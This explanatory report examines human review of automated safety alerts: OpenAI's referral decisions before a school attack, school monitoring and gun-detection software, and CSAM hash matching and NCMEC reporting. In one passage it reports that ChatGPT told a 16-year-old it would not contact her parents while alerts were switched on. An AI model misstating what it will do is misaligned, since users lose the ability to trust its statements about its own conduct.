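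There are good reasons to require a senior person's agreement before a company reports a customer to the police, but requiring approval only for reporting makes not reporting the default. Staff at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline instead need a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate the highest-risk families. A chatbot company could similarly refer a case to the police whenever its investigators recommend it, unless a named executive records a reason for refusing.

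By banning Van Rootselaar, OpenAI let her know it had noticed her, but it didn't tell anyone who could check on her or help her. The ban also separated her later messages from her earlier ones. The amended complaint alleges that she discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning on the second account and that she last used ChatGPT on the day of the attack. If that is true, detection did fail on the second account, because OpenAI either did not flag those messages or did not connect them with a user it had already banned.

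OpenAI may also have missed a chance to reconsider. O'Leary wrote that the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold could reread the most serious cases it has already closed, which should be far fewer than its new flags.

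### What one case cannot show

The reviewers had to judge the June 2025 messages alongside those of other users who wrote about guns, without knowing, as readers now do, what would happen in February. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar users never hurt anyone.

That number affects how many unnecessary reports the police would receive. Suppose a company bans 20 accounts a year for conversations like these and one of the users later attacks someone. Reporting all 20 would send the police 19 unnecessary reports, which seems acceptable. If the company bans 2,000 accounts and reports them all, the police would receive 1,999 unnecessary reports for the same attack. These figures are invented, but OpenAI would need the real ones to choose a sensible threshold for reporting, and the public would need them to judge its choice.

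The case also can't show what the police would have done with a report. They might have visited the family and prevented the attack, or found nothing they could act on. OpenAI argues in its motion that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. The refusals suggest that the software repeatedly detected something dangerous, so they are hardly an argument against a referral. The lack of an identified target is a better argument, because police would have had less information to act on, although they could still have spoken to her.

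### Other companies

Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a Stanford Medicine laboratory to compare ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. It found that all four consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people, despite improvements in how they handle explicit talk of suicide. The comparison covered only the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show which companies have people read flagged conversations, how quickly they do so or whether they tell a parent.

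To compare human review at Google, Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI fairly, testers would need to set up accounts for the same invented teenagers on each service, with a linked parent wherever the company offers that. They would need to keep the accounts open for days and record every alert. They would also need the companies' logs to find out whether an alert was missing because the software made a mistake or because a reviewer decided not to send it.

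### How sure should a reviewer be?

A reviewer who tells someone about a child may prevent a death or may cause trouble for nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the good that a warning does if it is, and *C* the harm it does if it is not. If warning someone and staying silent are the only options, a warning is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

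If a needless text message to a parent does a hundredth as much harm as a justified one prevents, the reviewer should send it whenever the probability that it is justified is above about 1%. If a needless police visit does a tenth as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold is about 9%. These ratios are invented, but they show why it makes sense to warn parents at a lower probability than the police. They also suggest that "imminent and credible" may be too strict, since most people would probably not use those words for a one-in-ten chance.

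If a parent is violent, *B* may be negative, because the alert could put the child in more danger even if the reviewer is right about the risk of suicide. If *B* is negative, no probability is high enough to justify telling that parent.

Amara, the invented 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. She tells ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. OpenAI's help page mentions no exception for such a case, though reviewers may have internal instructions. California's SB 1119 has one, but it helps only if someone notices the danger. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation is much more likely to notice it than one who sees only the message about suicide.

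Most parents are not dangerous, and silence also leaves children at risk. These are reasons to alert most parents, but not all of them. For teenagers whose parents may be dangerous, OpenAI could adapt its Trusted Contact feature, which lets adults choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious suicide risk. Someone like Amara could then name an aunt or a teacher. OpenAI would have to make sure the person was a suitable adult and not, for example, a 19-year-old boyfriend.

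### Privacy and the police

Part of the privacy objection is that strangers read the private messages of some teenagers who were never in danger. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules, but a lower threshold for review would still expose the messages of more such teenagers.

The company's freedom to decide what to disclose is another concern. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) warns that the records belong to a company that can choose to disclose them. OpenAI's published criteria are so general that a 15-year-old cannot know in advance what will lead the company to contact her parents or the police.

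Supporters of earlier warnings answer that privacy should give way when a life is at stake. One commentator quoted by Science and Technology Daily argues that parents have a right to know in cases of extreme risk and calls for shorter review times. An alert without a transcript also reveals much less than the conversation itself. These arguments are convincing when a child has asked for a suicide plan, but they get weaker as companies lower the threshold for alerts and more of the alerts concern children who were never in danger.

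Privacy can protect a child, because a teenager who expects ChatGPT to report her may stop confiding in it, and then nobody will see the warning signs. A company could study how many teenagers, if any, react this way. Telling teenagers nothing about alerts is a poor solution. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact the parents, even though alerts were switched on. A child who believed that and then saw her mother receive an alert would have good reason not to trust the service again.

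A needless police visit does more harm than an embarrassing text message. Officers may arrive at the home of a frightened child who has done nothing illegal, and the consequences for the family may last a long time. Instead of calling the police, a company could have a clinician contact the user, or it could alert a parent if that is safe. These steps suit cases where the risk is uncertain and there is still time. They would be a poor substitute for an emergency call if someone had written that she was leaving for the school with a gun.

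Therapists face a similar choice under legal rules. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, not all therapists have to report self-harm, but they must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues in its motion that it has no such "special duty to warn". By its description, a psychotherapist's duty arises when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person".

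The comparison with therapists has limits because OpenAI's reviewers, unlike therapists, don't know the people they are assessing. OpenAI says it doesn't have the duty that therapists have, but its revised criteria go beyond that duty by allowing a referral even if the user names no target. These criteria are only company policy, and OpenAI can change them at any time.

Eby has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now runs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, also objects to leaving that decision to the companies. A legal threshold would make it harder for executives to overrule investigators for commercial reasons and would give teenagers a public rule to rely on. But it could also lead companies to report every doubtful case to avoid penalties. Legislators could reduce that risk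 by requiring companies to publish how many cases they refer and asking the police to record how many reports prove useful.

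## Human review of AI alerts in schools

A school that receives an alert about a pupil can send an adult to find her, which a chatbot company can't do. Many American schools pay for software that scans what pupils write and produces such alerts, and some also use cameras to detect guns. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of teachers said their school had used technology in 2021–22 to track pupils' activity on school or personal devices.

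### From a pupil's document to the school

The American company Gaggle sells software that can read the emails, documents, links and calendar entries in a pupil's Google or Microsoft school account, according to the AI Incident Database. An alert passes through several stages, which Gaggle describes in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* and in a product sheet (Gaggle, 2023).

1. The software uses keywords and machine learning to pick out writing that may indicate self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence.
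2. A company reviewer reads the item in context and discards it if it is a false positive.
3. If it seems to involve a mental health problem, a threat or harm to a pupil, a second reviewer decides how serious and urgent it is.
4. The company emails the school about questionable content, or phones immediately if a pupil's life or well-being seems to be in imminent danger.

Gaggle says it responds to the most serious cases in about 15 minutes, but the school may be closed by then. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that 12 monitored pupils around the clock. Two of them, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they would contact the police "as needed" after hours. In January 2026, Gaggle began selling a service to handle schools' alerts at night, at weekends and during holidays.

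Gaggle's software scanned nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year, and people reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, according to the company's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025). Gaggle sent 482,203 incidents to school districts. Its reviewers therefore saw roughly one in 800 scanned items, and it sent districts roughly one incident for every 18 items reviewed. As with chatbots, these figures don't show how many dangerous messages were among the billions of items that no reviewer read.

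Not every company has reviewers. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 companies mentioned a human review team on their websites. They counted Gaggle among the other eight, but Gaggle says it has reviewers, so the true number is probably at least seven. The qualifications of Gaggle's reviewers are disputed. Gaggle calls them trained safety professionals, while pupils suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle outsources the work to contractors.

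### What arrives at the district

Most of the available district figures come from journalists or the districts themselves. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), from the Associated Press, reports on Lawrence and on Polk County, Florida. The figures for Vancouver, Washington, come from a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation, reproduced in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Littleton, Colorado, gave its own account in EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025).

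| District | What the figure counts | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | More than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to the district | 10 months | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues | Lurye |
| Vancouver | Nearly 2,200 pupils with a Gaggle alert, about 10% of enrolment | October 2023 to October 2024 | Not stated | Value the Markets |
| Littleton | More than 2,000 alerts | An average busy week | Several hundred needed follow-up | EdTech Magazine |
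| Polk County | Nearly 500 Gaggle alerts that reached the school safety programme | 4 years | 72 involuntary hospitalisations | Lurye |

Lawrence received about 28 alerts a week and Littleton about 2,000, but the difference doesn't mean pupils in Littleton were in more danger. Lawrence's staff saw only what Gaggle's reviewers had passed on, whereas in Littleton a district employee reviews every alert. The software there also flags profanity and "medical concerns" as well as threats.

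The Lawrence figure is the most useful of the four because it covers the alerts that remained after the company's own review. Only about a third of those alerts were justified, if the school officials judged them correctly. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student told the Associated Press that the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". A teacher would recognise an assignment at once, but a company reviewer may not know about it.

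In one photography class, the software wrongly detected nudity in students' photographs, and the principal's office called the students in. The system had already deleted the photographs from their school accounts, removing the evidence that a human reviewer at the school needed. Students could show that the alert was false only because some had copies on their own devices. District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

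A false alarm can still be useful. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. But at the district's arts school, about a quarter of pupils had an alert within a year, and one was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Some of her classmates probably became more careful about what they wrote.

### Who has time to read the alerts?

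The Lawrence school district introduced Gaggle in November 2023. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, principals and other administrators received nearly 190 alerts in the first few weeks, many outside school hours, and the superintendent and a board member said insufficient training had left staff overwhelmed.

Littleton found that its IT staff couldn't keep up with the alerts and hired a full-time technician to review them. At 2,000 alerts in a 40-hour week, the technician would have 72 seconds for each, even doing nothing else. Some alerts need less time than that. For example, suicide flags rose when classes read *Romeo and Juliet*, and the word "bomb" set off many alerts during a storm known as a bomb cyclone.

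The technician has advantages over someone at a software company. The technician used to be a court-appointed advocate for children, knows the pupils and can recognise patterns in their behaviour. Staff usually reach a pupil 30 to 45 minutes after a flag. In one case, a pupil had scheduled a goodbye note to go out at 3:30 p.m., when the pupil would have left school. Staff got the pupil help before the school day ended.

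A change of software can also change who reviews the alerts. Lawrence later replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of a human review team on ManagedMethods' website in 2024. If the company had no such team when Lawrence switched, Lawrence's own staff would have had to do the first review as well as the second.

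The district didn't announce the change, and student journalists waited months for the records. A federal judge found that the district hadn't acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in the students' legal fees. Their wider lawsuit alleges that the monitoring amounts to "drag-net searches and seizures" without suspicion. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

### When an alert leads to the police or a hospital

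In Polk County, about one in seven of the alerts that reached the safety programme led to an involuntary hospitalisation under Florida's Baker Act, which lets authorities require a mental health evaluation if a person poses a risk to themselves or others. The 72 children hospitalised were a small share of the district's more than 100,000 pupils, but the figures don't show how many of them needed to go to hospital or whether anyone tried a less drastic step first. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic and damaging.

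A Tennessee case shows how little human review can achieve when the law requires an immediate report. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tanned skin in a chat connected to her school email. She answered with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

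Her mother argues that the rest of the chat showed the message wasn't a threat. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little room to judge how serious a message is. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". That is a fair criticism, but a company that sells alerts in a state with such a law can expect some of them to end in arrests, and should consider this when deciding which messages to pass on.

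According to District Administration, the research organisation RAND recommends that schools limit their reliance on the police when responding to alerts and record how often the police become involved.

### Cameras that look for guns

Other schools use software that searches live camera footage for visible weapons. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems had it. No such system is completely accurate, so a person has to check every alert. The district's security office usually does this, although some vendors offer to do it for an extra fee.

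In 2023, Baltimore County's schools introduced Omnilert, a system that sends an alert when it detects something that resembles a gun. Trained safety staff look at the image and either validate or cancel the alert. They call the police only if they validate it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert had produced thousands of alerts and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Without human review, police could have made thousands of unnecessary trips to the county's schools.

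Reviewers can't help if the system doesn't detect the gun. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* reports that a Nashville school's detection system missed a shooter's weapon because of his position relative to the camera. Nashville's schools then installed a similar system across the district, and by March 2026 it had detected at least six guns. This is evidence that the technology can find real weapons, but the share it finds is unknown.

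### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a pupil, was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

1. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued an alert for review.
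2. Between 7:05 and 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
3. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
4. At 7:23, the first officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen said that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty crisp bag. He told a television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

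The reviewers made the correct decision 11 minutes before the principal's report and 17 minutes before the police arrived. It had no effect on what happened to Allen because it did not reach the people who acted on the alert.

The inspector general's investigation explains how the principal missed the cancellation. Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. Anyone viewing the image this way on a phone could overlook the separate text message that cancelled the alert. The principal tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

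The police department also failed to connect the alert that one of its employees had helped to cancel with a later phone call about a person with a weapon. The call stemmed from the same alert, and the department sent officers 11 minutes after the cancellation. Those officers may not have known that the report came from Omnilert. If the caller had said so, someone could have checked the alert's status before the officers drew their guns.

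The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that several people usually receive each alert so that somebody is sure to follow it up. This makes it less likely that everyone will miss a real gun. But when an alert is cancelled, every recipient who can call the police has to see the cancellation. The inspector general therefore recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts and have all staff use the Omnilert app, so that they see the same information in the same format. He also recommended training twice a year.

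Changing the software would probably help more than training. A cancellation could replace the original alert on every screen, even where someone has already opened the video. The district could also delay the alert to principals until a reviewer had validated it or two minutes had passed. Two minutes might matter if there really were a gunman, but the reviewers at Kenwood needed no longer than that.

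Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part in both the alert and the principal's response. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias because it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a system that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example in poor light. To check for bias, the district would have to compare how often Omnilert wrongly flags pupils of each race and how often staff then call the police.

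### Lives saved

Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, according to the digital rights group EFF. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, calls the company's data self-reported and unverifiable. Counting a life as saved means assuming that the pupil would have died without the alert.

Users' estimates are even harder to believe. Records in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* cite a survey in which users of monitoring software credited it with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. That would be five suicides in two years at a high school of 1,000 pupils. Hardly any school lost pupils to suicide at that rate before the software existed, so most respondents must have been counting pupils who would have survived anyway.

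Littleton is more careful. It had six suicides in a four-year period and has had two since the pandemic, but the district doesn't attribute the fall to any single factor. The fall could also be chance. If the underlying rate hadn't changed and the two periods were equally long, eight deaths would divide at least this favourably about 14% of the time:

(1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 2⁸ = 37 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.14

A district is most likely to buy monitoring software after a few years with unusually many deaths, when the number would tend to fall even without it. Alerts have clearly led staff to pupils who needed help, as with the scheduled goodbye note, but such cases can't show how many of those pupils would otherwise have died or found help in another way.

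In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, RAND researchers Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues (2024) found limited understanding of how these programs work and how they may benefit or harm pupils. Some interviewees described successes, while others worried about accuracy, oversight and privacy. In an essay for *Time*, RAND researchers wrote that no study had followed up flagged pupils to count correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases.

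O'Daffer and colleagues noted in July 2025 that there was still little research on whether the software improves outcomes for pupils. In December 2025, the Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection reduces incidents. Some Maryland districts reported fewer weapons and less fear, but those reports covered metal detectors as well as cameras.

### What pupils lose when adults read everything

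An alert can reveal more about a pupil than the danger that triggered it. Suppose a boy writes to a friend that classmates are bullying him for being gay and that he can't stand it any more. If the school shows this message to his parents, it discloses his sexuality as well as his distress, which could put him at risk if they are hostile. Education Week (2021) reported a warning that flagging could expose gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender pupils to harassment and stigma. O'Daffer and colleagues also list outing among the potential harms, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

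Human review can reduce this risk if the reviewer controls what the parents learn. A counsellor could first ask their son whether it is safe to call them, and could then tell them that he has talked about suicide but not show them the message.

Other people may see the text too. The Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation found that screenshots of pupils' writing were not properly protected. Pupils without their own computer are more exposed to these risks because they do more of their private writing on school devices.

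The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argues that monitoring also discourages pupils from looking for help online. This is plausible, since a pupil who knows the school will see a search for "how to stop cutting" may decide not to type it. Some pupils in Littleton already write with the software in mind. When they quote songs in their documents, they add a note asking the school not to flag them. However, Littleton's student advisory committees said they accepted the loss of privacy because it could help someone, though their members may not speak for pupils who have something to hide from their parents.

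If pupils do hold back, the school's own figures could make the software look successful. Alerts about self-harm would fall because pupils had stopped writing about it on school accounts, even if they were harming themselves as often as before.

### The comparison that is missing

To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare schools that use the software with similar schools that don't. Comparing flagged pupils with unflagged ones wouldn't work, because the flagged pupils should be at higher risk from the start. Comparing the same school before and after it adopts the software has the problems seen in Littleton.

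A fairer test would use schools that were all about to buy the software. Researchers could randomly choose half to start now and half to start two years later, while both groups kept their usual counselling. They would follow every pupil, flagged or not, and compare hospital treatment for self-harm between the groups, as the Colorado child-protection trial did with injuries. They would also need to count arrests and involuntary examinations, and ask pupils anonymously whether they would seek help. A third group of schools could spend the same money on counsellors, since many districts have to choose between counsellors and software.

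Such a trial would have to be large. If 10 in 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year and the software prevents a fifth of those deaths, a one-year trial would need about 3.5 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Hospital treatment for self-harm is much more common. If 500 in 100,000 pupils needed it each year, about 70,000 pupils per group would be enough to detect the same proportional reduction, or somewhat more because pupils at the same school resemble one another. Both rates are illustrative, but they show why no single district can tell whether the software prevents suicides by counting its own deaths.

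School shootings are too rare even for that. Districts could instead test the cameras by having staff carry replica guns past them when the buildings are empty, and record how many guns the software detects and how long the reviewers' decisions take to reach the police.

Districts often buy monitoring software with federal grants, so the government could make a staggered start a condition of the money.

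## Human review in the detection of child sexual abuse material

American companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation, has run since 1998. People at the company that finds a file, at NCMEC and at a police department may each look at it. In much of the United States, police can open a reported file without a warrant only if someone at the company opened it first.

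### From an upload to a police officer

Companies use two kinds of software to find images of child sexual abuse. Matching software computes a string of characters, called a hash, that identifies each file, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match near-copies, such as a resized picture. Hash matching cannot detect new images, so companies use classifiers for those, which estimate from the picture itself whether it shows abuse.

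Matching therefore depends on earlier human review. The privacy group EPIC quotes a court declaration in which a Google manager says that at least one employee views each image before Google adds its hash to the company's list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. Repeated review is worthwhile because one wrong entry could produce a false match every time someone uploads the picture. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies used it.

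When the software flags a file, the company can either report it automatically or have an employee look at it. Lauren Coffren (2025) testified to the US Senate that companies must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but don't have to search for it or include much information in their reports.

NCMEC's analysts label the files with details such as the child's estimated age, try to work out where the offence took place and make the report available to the police there. They also look for children in immediate danger. In 2024, NCMEC's systems alerted staff to more than 1,400 possible cases a day. In 2025, NCMEC escalated about 53,000 urgent reports to the police, or 145 a day. If the number of alerts was similar in 2025, roughly one in ten led to an escalation.

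The police then have to decide which of the remaining reports to investigate. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), based on interviews with 66 people, describes how hard this is. An officer may have two reports, each about someone who uploaded a single image. One leads nowhere and the other uncovers a child the uploader is still abusing, but nothing in the reports shows which to investigate first.

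### How often the software is wrong

Published error rates for matching differ enormously. In its 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law on child sexual abuse, the European Commission cited an estimate of no more than one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching software. Before using billions of items from the public web to train AI models, Amazon scanned the items for known abuse images. The software flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025, and Amazon reported them all to NCMEC. People reviewed them afterwards, and Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, that 99.60% were false positives. The remaining 4,376 were abuse material.

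Amazon's false positive rate was still low. If it scanned at least two billion items, the software wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Precision was very low because abuse images were so rare, as dangerous conversations were in the chatbot example. At the rate cited for PhotoDNA, however, a scan of that size would probably have produced no false matches.

The likely explanation is that Amazon used what it called an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Exact matching has no threshold, so Amazon was presumably accepting near-copies by a loose standard. This is sensible for cleaning training data, because deleting a harmless picture does almost no harm, but it is a poor way to decide what to report to the police.

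The Commission's assessment cited a classifier from the American non-profit Thorn. The classifier could be set so that 99.9% of the files it flagged were abuse material, and at that setting it found 80% of the abuse material in the test data. Its precision would be much lower in ordinary photo libraries, where abuse material is rarer. If half the test files showed abuse, the false positive rate would be about 0.08%. In a collection where one photograph in 100,000 shows abuse, the same classifier would then flag about 100 harmless pictures for every one that shows abuse.

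Before Grassley's inquiry, Amazon already had people check matches in Amazon Photos, where customers store their own pictures. It now also has people confirm detections from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

### Why it matters whether anyone looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Under the "private search" doctrine, police without a warrant may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but may not go further than that party did.

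The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) applied this to a hash match. Google's software found that four images attached to a man's emails matched images Google employees had classified as child pornography. Google reported the attachments and NCMEC forwarded them, without anyone at either organization opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for the man's email account and home.

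The court held that the officer's search was unlawful and vacated the conviction. It found that by looking at Wilson's images, the officer had learned important new information and intruded further on Wilson's privacy than Google had. The government also hadn't proved that the images Google's employees saw earlier were exact duplicates of Wilson's. Even if they were, the court reasoned, an employee's viewing of someone else's copy did not remove Wilson's right to privacy in his own.

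Other federal appeals courts disagree. The Fourth Amendment blog post *CA11* (2026) quotes a July 2026 Eleventh Circuit decision that describes the split.

| Does a hash match alone let police open the file without a warrant? | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|
| Yes | Fifth (2018), Sixth (2020), Eleventh (2026) |
| No | Ninth (2021), Second (2024), Fourth (2026) |

The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that Google's computer saved one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded. This reasoning is persuasive for an exact copy of an image that someone classified correctly, but much less so for a near-copy. Amazon's false positives show that a "match" can include files flagged in error. A court would need to know which kind of hash the company used before relying on the "near-perfect accuracy" that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits emphasised.

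In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits in a case where police were the first to open a 16-second video that Snapchat had flagged. The court found a "virtual certainty" that opening the video would reveal nothing significant that the scan had not already revealed (opinion on FindLaw). In April, the defendant asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision (*Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026).

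A report can still lead to a conviction if no one viewed the file before reporting it. The Second Circuit wrote in *United States v. Maher* that a hash match "may well" give police enough grounds for a warrant to open the file. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), Justice Crawford likewise thought in the Wisconsin case that the match and the subscriber's details were enough to justify searching the defendant's home, whether or not anyone had watched the video.

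In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had flagged 156 files and an employee had viewed 31 of them. A police department then opened at least three of the others, according to the blog post *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026). The court found a violation but let the conviction stand because the link between the violation and the later evidence was too weak. The officers would have avoided the violation if they had opened only files the employee had already viewed.

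For a child in danger, the main harm from an unviewed report is delay. AOL reported in 2024 that waiting for a warrant can add days or weeks. NCMEC can't open the file either, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC acts as a government body or agent. Its analysts therefore can't help police judge how urgent the report is. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that companies often don't fill in the box on the reporting form that shows whether anyone viewed the file, so NCMEC has to treat some viewed files as unviewed.

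### How many reports police can use

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. The 2025 total includes the 1,093,671 reports that Amazon retracted. Without them it is about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 total. Coffren attributes part of the fall in 2024 to a new way of bundling reports about viral images, and the rest to less reporting by a few companies and to end-to-end encryption, which stops companies from seeing what their users send. A lower total therefore doesn't mean that less abuse took place.

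There is no clear figure for the share of all reports that police can act on. NCMEC counts a report as a "referral" if the company supplied enough information for police to act, and as "informational" if it didn't or if the image is viral. For 2025 it gives 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which add up to more than the number of reports it received. It also says more than 10% of companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

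The figures for individual companies come from NCMEC's March 2026 letter to Grassley, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) and, for Facebook and Instagram, in The Washington Times (2026).

| Service | Reports in 2025 | Usefulness to police |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None actionable |
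| Snapchat | 752,000 | Over 80% of those with police feedback not actionable |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% not actionable until the company resubmitted them |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% included a location |
| Facebook and Instagram | Most of Meta's nearly 11 million | Police closed 28% and 36% for lack of information |

Police don't give feedback on every report, and the reports they complain about may be worse than average, so the Snapchat figure may not apply to the rest. But many of these failures had nothing to do with whether a picture showed abuse. Even if a reviewer at Grindr had confirmed every image correctly, police would still not have known where to find the child.

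Companies also have a reason to report too much, since failing to report can be illegal and they seldom face consequences for reporting something harmless. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law.

Police may be unable to follow up an automated judgement if the report doesn't explain it. Meta, for example, reported suspicious conversations in which its age classifier indicated that a user who claimed to be an adult was really a child. According to Meta (2026), police replied that judges would not authorise requests for more records because the reports didn't explain why Meta believed the user was a child. Meta now explains the technology, includes at least 30 messages from the conversation, and marks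 cases where only the classifier suggests that the user is a child.

According to Meta, NCMEC also made a coding error, which sent lower-priority reports straight to the police task forces that investigate crimes against children. Fixing the error cut the number of Meta's reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports of abuse imagery. The fix saved investigators more time than most changes to human review could have.

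NCMEC has since told Grassley that all eight companies he questioned have improved their reporting.

### AI-generated images

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon, which made 1.1 million of that year's reports. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse images of real children in training data, not pictures that AI had made. Amazon later reviewed the images and found that almost none showed abuse.

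The rest still amount to about 400,000 reports, six times as many as in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 182,000 that involved users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In another 133,000 or so, the reporting company didn't explain how AI was involved. The growth has probably continued, since the IWF (2026), a British hotline, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

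People have been much better than companies' reporting systems at identifying AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent reports labelled only about 11,000. Some companies may have recognised more such files without labelling them in their reports.

Police need to tell AI-generated images from real ones because a real child may need to be found. But the distinction can mislead them, because AI-generated images can also have real victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 such victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. An officer who gave every AI-generated image the lowest priority would miss those children. New AI-generated images also match no known hash, so a classifier or a person has to check each one, even with the EU's new ban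 on systems that produce them.

### A father's photographs

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied them to Google Photos. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

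Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. The pictures were new, so they could not have been on any list of known images. A classifier had flagged them, and a Google reviewer had looked at them and agreed with the flag.

Mark appealed and explained the infection. Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason. He lost his email, years of family photographs and his phone number, which was also provided by Google. Google had reported him to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police searched his account under a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't tell Mark because neither his phone number nor his email worked. Mark later sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

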